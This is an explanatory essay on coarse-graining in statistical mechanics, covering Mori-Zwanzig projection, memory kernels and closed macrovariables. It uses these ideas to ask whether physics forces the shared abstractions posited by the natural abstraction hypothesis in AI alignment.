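# Coarse-graining theory as a test of when abstractions are forced by the physics

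## What it means for physics to force a summary

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with one that uses far fewer variables. Physicists do this whenever they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore its individual molecules. The practice works extremely well, and since about 2020 some artificial intelligence researchers have concluded from its success that the short description is already there in the physics, so any capable agent, human or machine, will find the same one. Whether that follows depends on how much of the summary the physics fixes and how much comes from whoever makes it.

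### A gas in a box

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) introduces the subject with a gas confined by a dividing wall to the left half of a container. When someone removes the wall, the gas spreads until it fills the container evenly, and from then on nothing visible changes.

The microstate of the gas is its exact condition at one instant. Specifying it takes three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum, so $n$ molecules need $6n$ numbers. Four litres of air hold roughly $10^{23}$ molecules, too many to list, so people measure macrovariables instead, such as volume, pressure, temperature, or the fraction of molecules in the left half. Macrovariables are quantities that could be computed from the microstate but discard nearly all of its information.

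An immense number of microstates share the same values of the chosen macrovariables, and the set of all of them is a macrostate. Swapping two identical molecules, for example, changes the microstate but not the macrostate. Since every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, a choice of macrovariables divides the space of microstates into pieces that do not overlap. Coarse-graining means recording only which piece the gas is in, rather than its exact microstate.

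A macrostate can take far fewer bits to specify than a microstate. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore calculated the difference for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, where internal energy is the only macrovariable that still fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, while specifying the microstate takes $6.6 \times 10^{20}$. Of those 33.3 bits, 28.9 carry information about the energy a millisecond later.

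None of this explains why a coarse-graining should draw its boundaries in one place rather than another. In his 1877 account of equilibrium, Ludwig Boltzmann divided the possible positions and momenta of a single molecule into a grid of cells and counted the molecules in each. His argument works only if the grid runs parallel to the position and momentum axes and the cells do not shrink to zero size. Philosophers and physicists have proposed several justifications for the grid, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none is entirely satisfactory.

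### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want), set out the usual version of the shared-summary idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts from the premise that people care about trees, cars and other people, but very little about quantum states. Getting a machine to respect human values therefore requires translating between human concepts, physical systems and whatever concepts the machine has learned. This would be much easier if the machine and humans already used the same concepts.

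Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims, each with its own kind of experiment. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" in space or time fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. To test this, one simulates something realistic in low-level detail and measures how many dimensions the long-distance information has. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech. To test this, one checks whether people recognise the summaries. The third, convergence, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" learn and use approximately the same summaries. To test this, one trains various learners in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known and looks for those abstractions inside the learners.

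A system might have several good short summaries, and different learners might settle on different ones. In the discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader made this point by separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", and accepted only the former. The success of science supports the useful abstraction hypothesis, but the hope for alignment rests mostly on the unique one. The argument for uniqueness was unfinished in 2022, when Wentworth said in the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, on AXRP, that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. The later literature, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page catalogues, ranges from work on natural latents (variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that can be read off from any one part) to essays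 with titles like *Abstractions are not Natural*.

Wentworth's standard example is a gas. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, a later post, he models the molecules as billiard balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. Any measurement of their starting positions has finite precision, and each collision magnifies the error. In the AXRP interview he said the error roughly doubles with each collision. At that rate, thirty collisions turn an error of a billionth of a radian in a ball's direction into an error of about one radian, which is too large for a useful forecast. Collisions don't change the total energy, however, so an observer who knows it to within one per cent today will know it to within one per cent next year. The same is true of the number of balls and the volume of the box. Wentworth argues that a superintelligence's instruments would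 also have finite precision, so it would track the same conserved quantities as a human physicist, spread its uncertainty as evenly as those quantities allow, and make the same predictions.

This argument works for a sealed box when the predictions concern large-scale behaviour and the starting positions are known to only a limited number of digits. The predictions must also be far enough ahead for chaos to have amplified the small errors in those positions. A physicist who wants to know how the gas spreads in the first millisecond after the wall comes out needs the density of the gas from place to place, which total energy, volume and number of particles don't provide.

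### Defining "forced"

Shalizi and Moore point out that, for a fixed amount of ideal gas, pressure and volume give the same macrostates as temperature and entropy, because each pair determines the other. The gas law $PV = NkT$, where $N$ is the number of molecules and $k$ is a constant, gives the temperature from the pressure and volume. The entropy then follows from the temperature and volume, and the steps can be reversed. An invertible change of variables like this is a relabelling. Alien physicists with no word for pressure would agree with human ones if their variables sorted microstates into the same sets. Pressure alone would not be a relabelling of the pair, because it groups together states that the pair distinguishes. The density at a thousand points would not be one either, because it divides the states much more finely.

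Now suppose someone has stated which quantity they want to predict, over what stretch of time, to within what error, and from what distribution of starting states. Some sets of macrovariables will be good enough, in the sense that their present values suffice to predict the quantity, within that error and over that time, for typical starting states. Of these, keep the ones that discard the most. If they all give the same macrostates, the dynamics force that summary. If they give different macrostates, the physics has left a choice open, and two agents can choose differently without either making a mistake. (Tiny mismatches do not count. Two thermometers with slightly different markings cut up the microstates in slightly different places, but the stated error already covers that.)

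All four inputs are necessary. Without the quantity to predict, the best summary is a trivial one that Shalizi and Moore describe, which puts every microstate into a single macrostate and predicts that the gas will still be in it tomorrow. That prediction is always correct but useless. Without the error, the best summary is at the opposite extreme. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) notes that if accuracy were the only criterion, the best compression would map each microstate to itself.

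The time window matters just as much. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of ideal gas at standard temperature and suppose someone reads its pressure and internal energy once a year. Last year's readings are then no help in predicting this year's, even though the argon sample's energy is highly predictable over a millisecond. This is consistent with Wentworth's billiard balls because his box is sealed, whereas a gas at a fixed temperature exchanges heat with its surroundings, so its energy fluctuates.

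The usual macrovariables, such as temperature, pressure and density, fail completely for some starting states. If a gas spreads from the left half of a container to fill the whole, and the velocity of every molecule is then exactly reversed, the gas will gather back into the left half, even though the reversal leaves its temperature, pressure and density unchanged. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (Robertson 2018), which defends coarse-graining against the charge that it is anthropocentric, gives the similar example of a drop of ink that reassembles in a glass of water. The macrovariables succeed in practice because ordinary ways of preparing a gas practically never produce such a state.

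Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) arrived at nearly the same list in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, which sets out a way to compute the best macrostates for a system instead of choosing them by intuition. Their framework takes as given the microscopic dynamics, a distribution over starting states, an observable of interest, a measure of accuracy and a weighting of future times. For a flock of birds, the observable might be the flock's centre of mass rather than each bird's position. The scientist then solves for the macrostates, the rule by which they evolve, and the map from macrostates to predictions.

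Wolpert and colleagues also penalize computation, so a summary that is easier to compute can beat a more accurate one. That penalty depends on the agent's hardware as well as on the gas, so it doesn't belong in a definition of what the dynamics force. Real agents do have limited computation, though, and two agents facing identical physics could choose different summaries because of it.

### Three possible verdicts

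The gas example rules out the strongest verdict, that the dynamics force one summary whatever the inputs. Shalizi and Moore argue that if macrostates were purely objective, physicists would have to use a single level of description. Yet thermodynamics, which describes totals for the whole system, and hydrodynamics, which describes local densities, both pass their tests on the same fluids. Local densities are unnecessary for someone who wants only the totals, but they cannot be recovered from the totals.

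A weaker verdict is that the dynamics force a summary once the inputs are given. Shalizi and Moore report a theorem that starts from any choice of observables. These may predict their own future poorly, but their macrostates can be split further until the present macrostate contains everything relevant to the next one, and there is exactly one coarsest way to do this. The choice of observables is subjective, and the rest follows from the dynamics. This is the best support for the idea of a forced summary, but the theorem does not guarantee that the summary will be short. For some systems and observables, the coarsest self-predicting description might be almost as detailed as the microstate. Abstractability is the further claim that this seldom happens, and it needs separate evidence.

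The theorem also concerns only the best possible prediction. If agents accept some error, they can face a real choice even when every input is stated. Suppose someone sets two identical, unconnected pendulums swinging with independent random pushes of the same typical strength. The task is to predict both positions with at most half the squared error of always guessing that both pendulums hang straight down. An observer who tracks only the left pendulum meets that standard, and so does one who tracks only the right, but their summaries have nothing in common. This case gets the verdict "not forced even then". If the prediction had to be exact, the choice would disappear, because both observers would have to track both pendulums.

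The middle verdict matters most for the natural abstraction hypothesis, along with how far the inputs can vary before the forced summary changes. Agents differ in what they want to predict, how fast, and with what instruments, and Wentworth accepts that this affects which concepts they use. In his replies under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he grants that a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would never use the concept of snow. But he claims that the available concepts are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have a notion of snow cannot have notions that are arbitrarily close and yet different. An agent's macrostates should therefore stay the same under small changes in what it wants to predict and jump under larger ones. Whether they do depends on the dynamics, so the claim could be true for one system and false for another.

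### The order of the test

After setting out the claim and its inputs, the investigator picks a candidate set of macrovariables and applies Mori-Zwanzig projection. Projection keeps the part of any quantity that can be expressed in the chosen variables. It turns the microscopic equations into an exact equation for those variables, with separate terms for their present values, their past values and the detail they leave out. This works for good and bad choices alike, so projection alone cannot show that the physics forces a summary, but it does show what a candidate neglects. The investigator next checks closure, which means that the variables' present values are enough to predict their future within the stated error. Robertson stresses that nothing guarantees this. The investigator then looks for a timescale gap, a wide interval between the relaxation times of the slow and fast processes,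 to find out whether a few slow variables are enough over some time window, and how many are needed. Renormalization redescribes a model at larger and larger scales. The investigator uses it to determine which microscopic details still matter at large scales and whether systems that differ in those details end up with the same large-scale description. The investigator considers agents last, because if the physics leaves a summary open, it gives no reason to expect capable agents to agree on one.

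## Projecting the microscopic equations onto chosen variables

Suppose an investigator wants an equation for how a candidate summary changes, such as the fraction of a gas in the left half of its container. The microscopic laws give the rate of change of every molecule's position and momentum. But the fraction's rate of change depends on the velocities of the molecules near the middle, and the fraction contains no information about those velocities. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, which Sadao Nakajima, Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori developed between 1958 and 1965, makes up for the missing information with the history of the chosen variables and a noise term.

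### A spring with one variable left out

A weight hangs on a spring in a thick fluid. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting point and $y$ its velocity. In suitable units,

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = -x - gy,$$

where the prime means rate of change and $g$ is the strength of the friction. The pair $(x, y)$ is the microstate of this tiny system, and its present value fixes its whole future. Now suppose someone records only the position. Solving the second equation for $y$ gives

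$$y(t) = e^{-gt}\,y(0) - \int_0^t e^{-g(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds.$$

The spring's past pulls add up to produce the present velocity, and friction wears away the effect of each pull at rate $g$. Since $x' = y$, it follows that

$$x'(t) = -\int_0^t e^{-g(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds + e^{-gt}\,y(0).$$

The velocity has disappeared except for its starting value, and the derivation is exact. The integral is the memory term. Apart from the minus sign, its memory kernel is $e^{-gt}$, where $t$ is now the time elapsed since each past position. The last term looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know $y(0)$.

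When $g = 100$, the kernel falls to about a third of its initial size in 0.01 units of time. The position hardly changes in that time, so we can replace $x(s)$ inside the integral with the present value $x(t)$. The kernel integrates to $1/g$, which leaves $x' = -x/g$, an equation with no memory that predicts decay at a rate of 0.01. The true rate, given by the smaller-magnitude root of $\lambda^2 + g\lambda + 1 = 0$, is 0.010001, so the approximation is off by one part in ten thousand.

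When $g = 1$, the same approximation fails badly. The kernel now lasts about one unit of time, and the position changes a lot in that time. The memoryless equation predicts that a weight released from rest at $x = 1$ will creep towards zero and never cross it. The weight actually oscillates, passing zero at about $t = 2.4$ and reaching $x = -0.16$ before turning back.

One could also keep the velocity and discard the position. Since $x(t)$ is $x(0)$ plus the accumulated velocity,

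$$y'(t) = -g\,y(t) - \int_0^t y(s)\,ds - x(0).$$

This time the kernel is constant, so the velocity long ago matters as much as the velocity a moment ago. The noise term $-x(0)$ doesn't decay either. Increasing the friction doesn't make the memory term negligible. With $g = 100$, if we dropped only the memory term, we would predict that a weight released from rest at $x = 1$ soon reaches a velocity of $-0.01$ and keeps it forever, passing straight through the resting point. The real weight slows to a stop over a few hundred units of time.

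The difference follows from a formula in *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* (2016). For any linear system split into kept and discarded variables, the memory kernel is $A^{12}e^{(t-s)A^{22}}A^{21}$. From right to left, $A^{21}$ describes how the kept variables affect the discarded ones, the exponential describes how the discarded ones then evolve by themselves, and $A^{12}$ describes how they affect the kept ones in turn. The length of the memory therefore depends on how quickly a disturbance to the discarded variables decays. By itself, the spring's velocity decays at rate $g$, while its position stays constant, so the memory can be very short if the velocity is discarded but never fades if the position is discarded.

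### The general derivation

A similar elimination works for $10^{23}$ molecules with nonlinear forces, although nobody can solve for the discarded variables explicitly. The simplest version treats observables as vectors. *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (te Vrugt and Wittkowski, 2020) explains it for students. An observable is any function that assigns a number to each microstate, so every macrovariable is an observable, and so is the speed of a single molecule. One can add observables and multiply them by constants. Their lengths and angles come from an inner product $(X, Y)$, defined as the average of $XY$ over a chosen probability distribution on the microstates. Two observables that average to zero are at right angles when they are uncorrelated.

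The evolution operator $L$ turns an observable into its rate of change. For the spring, $L = y\,\partial_x + (-x - gy)\,\partial_y$, so $Lx = y$. After a time $t$, an observable $A$ has the value $A(t) = e^{tL}A$. The operator is linear even when the equations of motion are not, and *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* stresses that the linear equation is exactly equivalent to the original nonlinear one. However, the space of observables usually has infinitely many dimensions.

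Next comes the projection $P$, which keeps the part of any observable that the chosen variables can express. For a single chosen variable $A$, Mori's projection is

$$PX = \frac{(X, A)}{(A, A)}\,A.$$

This is the formula for the shadow that one arrow casts on the line through another, and a statistician would recognise it as a regression of $X$ on $A$. The complement $Q = 1 - P$ keeps the remainder. Applying the two to the rate of change of $A$ splits it in half:

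$$\frac{dA(t)}{dt} = e^{tL}LA = e^{tL}PLA + e^{tL}QLA.$$

Since $PLA$ is a multiple of $A$, say $\Omega A$, the first half is $\Omega A(t)$, which depends only on the present value of $A$. The other half is harder because $QLA$ starts with no component along $A$, but the full evolution $e^{tL}$ soon gives it one.

To separate that component, compare the true evolution with a fictitious one, $e^{tQL}$, which strips out the part along $A$ at every instant. Differentiating the product $e^{-tL}e^{tQL}$ gives $-e^{-tL}PLe^{tQL}$, because $QL - L = -PL$. Integrating from 0 to $t$ and multiplying by $e^{tL}$ then gives the Dyson identity:

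$$e^{tL} = e^{tQL} + \int_0^t e^{(t-s)L}\,PL\,e^{sQL}\,ds.$$

Now apply both sides to $QLA$, and write $F(t)$ for $e^{tQL}QLA$. $PLF(s)$ is again a multiple of $A$, say $K(s)A$, so the result is

$$\frac{dA(t)}{dt} = \Omega A(t) + \int_0^t K(s)\,A(t-s)\,ds + F(t).$$

This is the Mori-Zwanzig equation, with a direct term, a memory term and a noise term. With several chosen variables, $\Omega$ and $K$ become matrices. The equation for the spring's position is the special case in which the starting distribution makes $x$ and $y$ uncorrelated. In that case, $\Omega = 0$, $K(s) = -e^{-gs}$ and $F(t) = e^{-gt}y(0)$.

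The starting microstate determines the noise exactly, so the noise is not random despite its name. Ayaz, Dalton and Netz (2022), in *Generalized Langevin Equation with a Non-Linear Potential of Mean Force*, point out that it can appear random in a large system, where nobody knows the starting microstate. For an energy-conserving system in equilibrium, the noise also determines the memory: $K(s) = -(F(s), F(0))/(A, A)$. The same discarded molecules jostle a variable and slow it down, so the jostling and the drag last equally long.

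### Why exactness is no evidence for the variables

The derivation does not require $A$ to be a sensible choice. In a gas, the density obeys an equation of this form, but so does the summed height of every seventh molecule. The existence of such an equation is therefore no evidence that the physics favours its variables. As te Vrugt and Wittkowski say, the formalism cannot determine the relevant variables. According to the notebook page *Mori-Zwanzig Formalisms* (2021), Philip Pechukas showed in 1967 that an equation of the same form can be derived even without mechanics, for any quantity that varies smoothly enough and whose statistics don't change over time.

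The equation is also no easier to solve than the original problem, because calculating $F(t)$ requires following everything that the summary discarded. Di Pasquale, Hudson and Icardi (2018), in *Systematic derivation of hybrid coarse-grained models*, show the same difficulty in simulations that merge groups of atoms into beads, where the exact equations for the beads are as hard as those for the atoms. Peters (2008), in *Projection-operator formalism and coarse-graining*, writes of such equations, "Nothing is lost, but neither anything is gained." The equation becomes useful when someone approximates the memory and the noise and can say what the approximation leaves out.

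Calling these equations exact assumes the Dyson identity. Widder and Schilling (2026), in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*, found that physicists have generally taken this identity for granted. It has been proved for Mori's projection onto a finite number of well-behaved variables, but for Zwanzig's nonlinear projection, nobody has yet proved in general that the fictitious evolution $e^{tQL}$ exists and is unique. Widder and Schilling also note that Mori's equation follows, without projections, from the standard theory of Volterra equations, which involve integrals over the past. Its form is therefore even weaker evidence about the physics.

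### Mori's projection and Zwanzig's

Mori's projection keeps only linear combinations of the chosen variables, while Zwanzig's keeps every function of them. Zwanzig's projection replaces an observable $X$ with its conditional expectation, the average of $X$ over all microstates in the same macrostate, weighted by the chosen distribution.

Mori's and Zwanzig's projections can give completely different results. Suppose $A$ is distributed symmetrically about zero, and take $X = A^2$. Since $A$ determines $X$ exactly, Zwanzig's projection returns $A^2$, but Mori's returns zero because $A^2$ and $A$ are uncorrelated. As te Vrugt and Wittkowski explain, $A$ and $A^2$ point in different directions in the space of observables, so Mori's projection onto $A$ alone puts any dependence on $A^2$ into the memory and the noise.

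Relabelling the variables leaves the macrostates unchanged, so it should not affect whether a summary counts as forced. Replacing $A$ by $A^3$ is a relabelling, since each can be recovered from the other. Zwanzig's projection depends on the variables only through their macrostates, so it stays the same. Mori's projection changes, because the multiples of $A^3$ are not multiples of $A$, and the memory kernel changes with it. A long memory under Mori's projection might therefore mean only that the investigator wrote a good variable in an awkward form.

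Zwanzig's version is harder to use, however. Ayaz and colleagues compare the two equations for a molecule's motion along a chosen coordinate, which both reproduce exactly. In Mori's equation the force and the friction are linear, which makes them easy to estimate, but all the nonlinear behaviour ends up in the noise. Zwanzig's equation contains a realistic nonlinear force, but its friction can depend on past positions and velocities in complicated ways that are very hard to extract from data.

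Peters argues for judging projections by how good their equations are after approximation, and on that basis he prefers Zwanzig's. Zwanzig's projection is a conditional expectation, which predicts an observable with the least squared error that the chosen variables allow. Peters explicitly sets aside the question of which variables to choose.

### What Dominy and Venturi's theorem settles

Dominy and Venturi (2016), in *Duality and Conditional Expectations in the Nakajima-Mori-Zwanzig Formulation*, justify this preference by proving that any projection meeting two conditions is a conditional expectation. First, if the projection keeps two observables, it must also keep their sum, their product and any multiple of them, because anyone who knows the two observables also knows these. Second, when applied to probability distributions instead of observables, the projection must turn each distribution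 into another probability distribution. Mori's projection generally fails the first condition, because it keeps $A$ and discards $A^2$.

The theorem establishes what kind of projection to use but doesn't select a particular one. In the procedure that Dominy and Venturi recommend, the user supplies the observables of interest and a probability distribution over microstates, which together determine a unique conditional expectation. One of their examples has a three-dimensional state $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ and an observable that depends only on the distance from the $x_3$ axis. With a bell-shaped distribution centred on the origin, the projection averages over cylinders around that axis. As they note, the same projection works for any dynamical system in those three dimensions, so the equations of motion play no part in choosing it.

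The damped spring shows how much the distribution matters. Suppose the starting states are such that weights at position $x$ have an average velocity of $cx$, for some constant $c$. Projecting onto $x$ then gives

$$x'(t) = c\,x(t) - (1 + gc + c^2)\int_0^t e^{-(g+c)s}\,x(t-s)\,ds + e^{-(g+c)t}\,\bigl(y(0) - c\,x(0)\bigr).$$

With $c = 0$, this is the earlier equation for the position. With $g = 100$, setting $c$ to minus the true decay rate, about $-0.010001$, makes $1 + gc + c^2$ exactly zero. The memory term then vanishes, and the direct term alone gives the correct decay rate. The value of $c$ changes how the equation divides the weight's motion into direct, memory and noise terms, but not the motion itself.

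Widder and Schilling warn that the name "memory term" can be misleading, because the term measures a coupling between the kept and discarded parts of the system. They construct projections onto slow and fast variables for which the term disappears.

When $g = 1$, however, the factor in front of the integral is $1 + c + c^2$, which is at least $3/4$ for every real $c$, so no choice of average velocity removes the memory from the position of a lightly damped spring. The dynamics determine this, even though the investigator chose the variable, the distribution and the projection.

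### A familiar equation that does not follow

Researchers who simulate polymers and proteins often describe a molecule by one coordinate $x$, such as the position of a group of atoms, and assume that it obeys

$$m\ddot{x} = -\frac{dW}{dx} - \int_0^t K(t-s)\,\dot{x}(s)\,ds + f(t),$$

where dots mean rates of change. The function $W$ is the potential of mean force. It equals $-kT$ times the logarithm of the equilibrium probability of $x$, where $T$ is the temperature, so it is lowest where the molecule spends most of its time. The memory term is linear in past velocity, and a standard relation ties $K$ to the noise $f$. The equation is popular because people can fit $W$ and $K$ to simulation data. It also looks like a Mori-Zwanzig equation, and at least two published papers claimed to derive it as one.

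The familiar equation combines the force from Zwanzig's projection with the friction from Mori's. Glatzel and Schilling (2021), in *The Interplay between Memory and Potentials of Mean Force*, showed that this combination is not exact in general. Zwanzig's projection does produce the force $-dW/dx$ under certain conditions, for example when $x$ is the centre of mass of a group of atoms and the projection also keeps its velocity. To find the memory term that accompanies this force, Glatzel and Schilling rewrote Zwanzig's projection as a Mori projection onto infinitely many functions of the position and velocity. The exact memory term is then an infinite sum with a separate kernel for each function, and the familiar equation keeps only the part that is linear in velocity.

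The sum is not an expansion in a small quantity, so the derivation doesn't limit the size of the other terms and can't justify dropping them. According to Glatzel and Schilling, both earlier derivations reached the familiar form by switching from one projection to the other partway through. Linear memory is justified when the coordinate fluctuates only slightly around its mean, but then the force becomes linear as well, and the interesting shape of $W$ is lost. Glatzel and Schilling conclude that the familiar equation has to be tested separately for each system.

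Ayaz and colleagues ran such a test on butane, a small hydrocarbon, in simulated water. Their coordinate was the angle by which the molecule twists around its central bond. They devised a hybrid projection whose equation contains the mean force, a memory term linear in past velocity, and another memory term that is nonlinear in past positions. The simulation data showed that the nonlinear memory was present and that the noise departed significantly from the usual bell curve. The familiar equation therefore gets the dynamics wrong even for this simple molecule, and a short kernel found by fitting it to data may reflect the fit more than the variable.

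### When the memory disappears

The equations physicists use for fluids and heat usually have no memory, and they run in only one direction, so density differences even out and do not build up again. The spring had friction in its microscopic law, but the laws for gas molecules work equally well in reverse. Deriving an irreversible equation without memory from them requires two further conditions. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (te Vrugt, 2021) sets out both conditions and explains why neither is enough alone.

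The memory kernel has to fade before the chosen variables change appreciably. One can then replace $A(t-s)$ by $A(t)$ inside the integral, as with the heavily damped spring, and extend the integral to infinity:

$$\frac{dA(t)}{dt} \approx \left(\Omega + \int_0^\infty K(s)\,ds\right)A(t) + F(t).$$

For the spring's velocity this integral is infinite, so the approximation does not make sense. It is more likely to work for a gas, because collisions turn information about the macrovariables into correlations between pairs of molecules and then spread it over larger and larger groups. The information would take far longer than the age of the universe to return to the macrovariables. But the kernel fades quickly only if the chosen variables include all the slow ones. A summary of very few variables easily misses a slow one, and *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) notes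 that this makes it hard to find a kernel that gives accurate statistics.

The other condition is that the starting probability must be spread over the microstates as evenly as the values of the macrovariables allow, with no hidden correlations between molecules. The noise then averages to zero. For the spring's position, with $c = 0$, this means that the starting velocities average to zero at every position. The velocity-reversed gas breaks this condition because its molecules have exactly the correlations needed to undo the expansion. The noise therefore pushes steadily in one direction.

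No choice of starting distribution will make a system's behaviour irreversible if its memory fades slowly, for example if the system returns to its starting state after a short time. te Vrugt connects the two conditions, on the starting distribution and on memory, to an idea from the philosopher David Wallace, which compares two procedures. The first evolves a distribution for a short time, smooths away everything except the macrovariables, and repeats these steps. The second evolves the original distribution exactly and smooths it only once, at the end. te Vrugt's analysis shows that the two procedures agree if the kernel fades within one short step and the noise averages to zero.

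Ordinary laboratory procedures tend to produce the right starting distribution. External forces hold the macrovariables at chosen values while everything else settles down, and then the experimenter switches the forces off. A wall that has kept a gas in the left half of its container for a while has the same effect. This settling down is itself irreversible, so it arguably cannot explain where irreversibility comes from, and te Vrugt accepts that a full explanation probably needs an assumption about the beginning of the universe. The equations alone give no direction of time. As te Vrugt and Wittkowski point out, making the same assumption about the distant future instead of the distant past would "prove" that entropy always decreases. But an investigator testing whether a summary is forced only needs to state the starting distribution along with the other inputs, not explain it.

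## Checking whether the chosen variables predict their own future

A Mori-Zwanzig equation exists for almost any choice of variables, so the next check is whether the variables are closed, meaning that their present values are enough to predict their future values. For a lightly damped weight on a spring, position alone is not closed, because a weight at its resting point could be moving either way, and its earlier positions are needed to tell which. Adding velocity as a second variable makes the set closed.

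Closure is a plausible reason to prefer one summary over another. If each system had exactly one closed summary, closure would also determine whether the physics forces a given summary.

### Why limited instruments don't justify a summary

Robertson distinguishes the question of why to coarse-grain at all from the question of why to choose a particular coarse-graining. The usual answer to both is that instruments have limited precision. Nobody can measure the exact microstate of a gas, so physicists group the microstates they can't tell apart. If that were the only justification, a coarse-graining would reflect the instruments more than the gas, and an agent with better instruments would have reason to use a different one.

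Robertson argues that measurement imprecision is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify a choice of variables. It isn't sufficient because variables that match the instruments perfectly can still fail to predict their own future, a point she takes from the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink. A ruler can measure the position of the lightly damped weight, for example, but that position alone doesn't predict its later values. Imprecision isn't necessary because physicists derive these equations without referring to the resolution of any instrument. To derive Boltzmann's equation for a dilute gas, they discard the correlations between molecules, and she doubts that better microscopes would change that.

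Her own answer to "why at all?" is that coarse-graining moves to a different level of description. She contrasts this with idealizations such as the frictionless plane, which distort the truth to make a problem easier. Adding friction makes that model more accurate, whereas restoring the discarded correlations to a coarse-grained gas only brings back the microscopic description and loses the useful equations.

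Robertson justifies a choice of variables by closure, which means that the variables predict their own future without the details they leave out. Summarising the population of Cambridge by its centre of mass is useless if the only way to find tomorrow's centre of mass is to follow every resident and average again. Her example of a good summary comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A small pattern called a glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. As long as nothing gets in its way, you can predict where it will be without working out what each cell does.

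On this account, people have to discover good coarse-grainings, because only certain choices of variables predict their own future. Robertson accepts that people's interests and abilities affect which coarse-grainings they find. For example, the centre of mass of Cambridge might follow a law that nobody is clever enough to notice. Creatures small enough to handle single molecules might not see the second law of thermodynamics as an obvious regularity.

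### How physicists look for closed variables

Robertson doesn't expect her criterion to help physicists discover new variables, and she expects the successful choices to have little in common. te Vrugt finds this much too pessimistic, because physicists already apply the criterion systematically. They look for variables that change slowly compared with the ones they leave out, and they know two good places to find them.

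Conservation laws make some variables change slowly. The mass in a region, for example, can change only by flowing across the boundary, which takes a long time if the region is large. Broken symmetry has the same effect. The atoms of a crystal could have lined up anywhere, so shifting the whole lattice takes no energy, and a displacement that varies gradually across the crystal relaxes slowly. Physicists who derive the elastic properties of crystals by projection therefore keep the density, the momentum and these gradual displacements.

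te Vrugt also loosens the criterion slightly. Robertson requires an equation with no explicit dependence on time, which would disqualify every system that a changing outside force pushes around. He takes the important requirement to be that the memory fades quickly enough to ignore.

They disagree more seriously about coarse-graining for an observer's convenience, which te Vrugt considers legitimate. Engineers simulating turbulence keep only the large eddies because their computers can't resolve the small ones, even though the small ones affect the large. Cosmologists have a similar problem. Einstein's equations for gravity are nonlinear, so inserting the average density of matter doesn't give the average behaviour of a universe full of galaxies and empty space. Nobody can solve the equations for the real distribution of matter, so te Vrugt and his colleagues used a Mori-Zwanzig projection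 to derive a correction.

These are good reasons to coarse-grain, but they don't make the resulting summary forced. Te Vrugt says engineers with better computers would abandon the cruder models of turbulence, and he describes the errors those models introduce as artefacts. An agent with a bigger computer would have no reason to use the engineers' summary. Closure is a better candidate for something all agents would have to respect.

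### Four states with five closed descriptions

Closure alone does not single out a summary, because the full microstate is always closed, and so is a constant, which assigns every microstate to the same macrostate.

One could ask for a description between the full microstate and a constant. *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems* recommends a "useful minimal description", whose macrovariables follow a law of their own and contain no more detail than is relevant to macroscopic behaviour. The actual microstate should also be typical of its macrostate. These requirements exclude the full microstate, and the word "useful" presumably excludes the constant. But a system can have several short, closed descriptions, as a very small example can show.

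Take a system with four states, numbered 1 to 4. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.5. With probability 0.49 it swaps within its pair, so that 1 and 2 change places, as do 3 and 4. With probability 0.01 it crosses to the other pair, from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 4, or back again. The table of probabilities, with the present state as the row and the next state as the column, is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.49 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0.49 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.49 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 0.49 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

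A grouping of the states is exactly closed if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. Someone who knows the present group can then predict the next one as well as someone who knows the exact state. There are three ways to divide four states into two pairs:

- **Low or high**, {1,2} and {3,4}. From every state, the probability of changing group is 0.01.
- **Odd or even**, {1,3} and {2,4}. From every state, it is 0.49.
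- **Outer or inner**, {1,4} and {2,3}. From every state, it is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.5.

All three are exactly closed. Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, and the only other closed groupings are the full state and the constant. Lumping states 2, 3 and 4 together fails, for example, because the probability of moving to state 1 is 0.49 from state 2 and zero from state 4.

Robertson is therefore right that most choices of variable fail, but the dynamics allow more than one that works. Suppose one observer records whether the state is low or high and another records whether it is odd or even. Each can predict their own variable as well as anyone could. In the long run, all four states are equally likely, so neither observer's reading gives any information about the other's reading at the same moment.

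The same thing happens in the Ehrenfest model, a standard model of diffusion that Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Software in the natural world*. The model has $n$ molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If $z$ molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. These probabilities are the same whichever $z$ molecules are on the left, so the count is closed. For 40 molecules, the count reduces about a trillion microstates to 41 macrostates.

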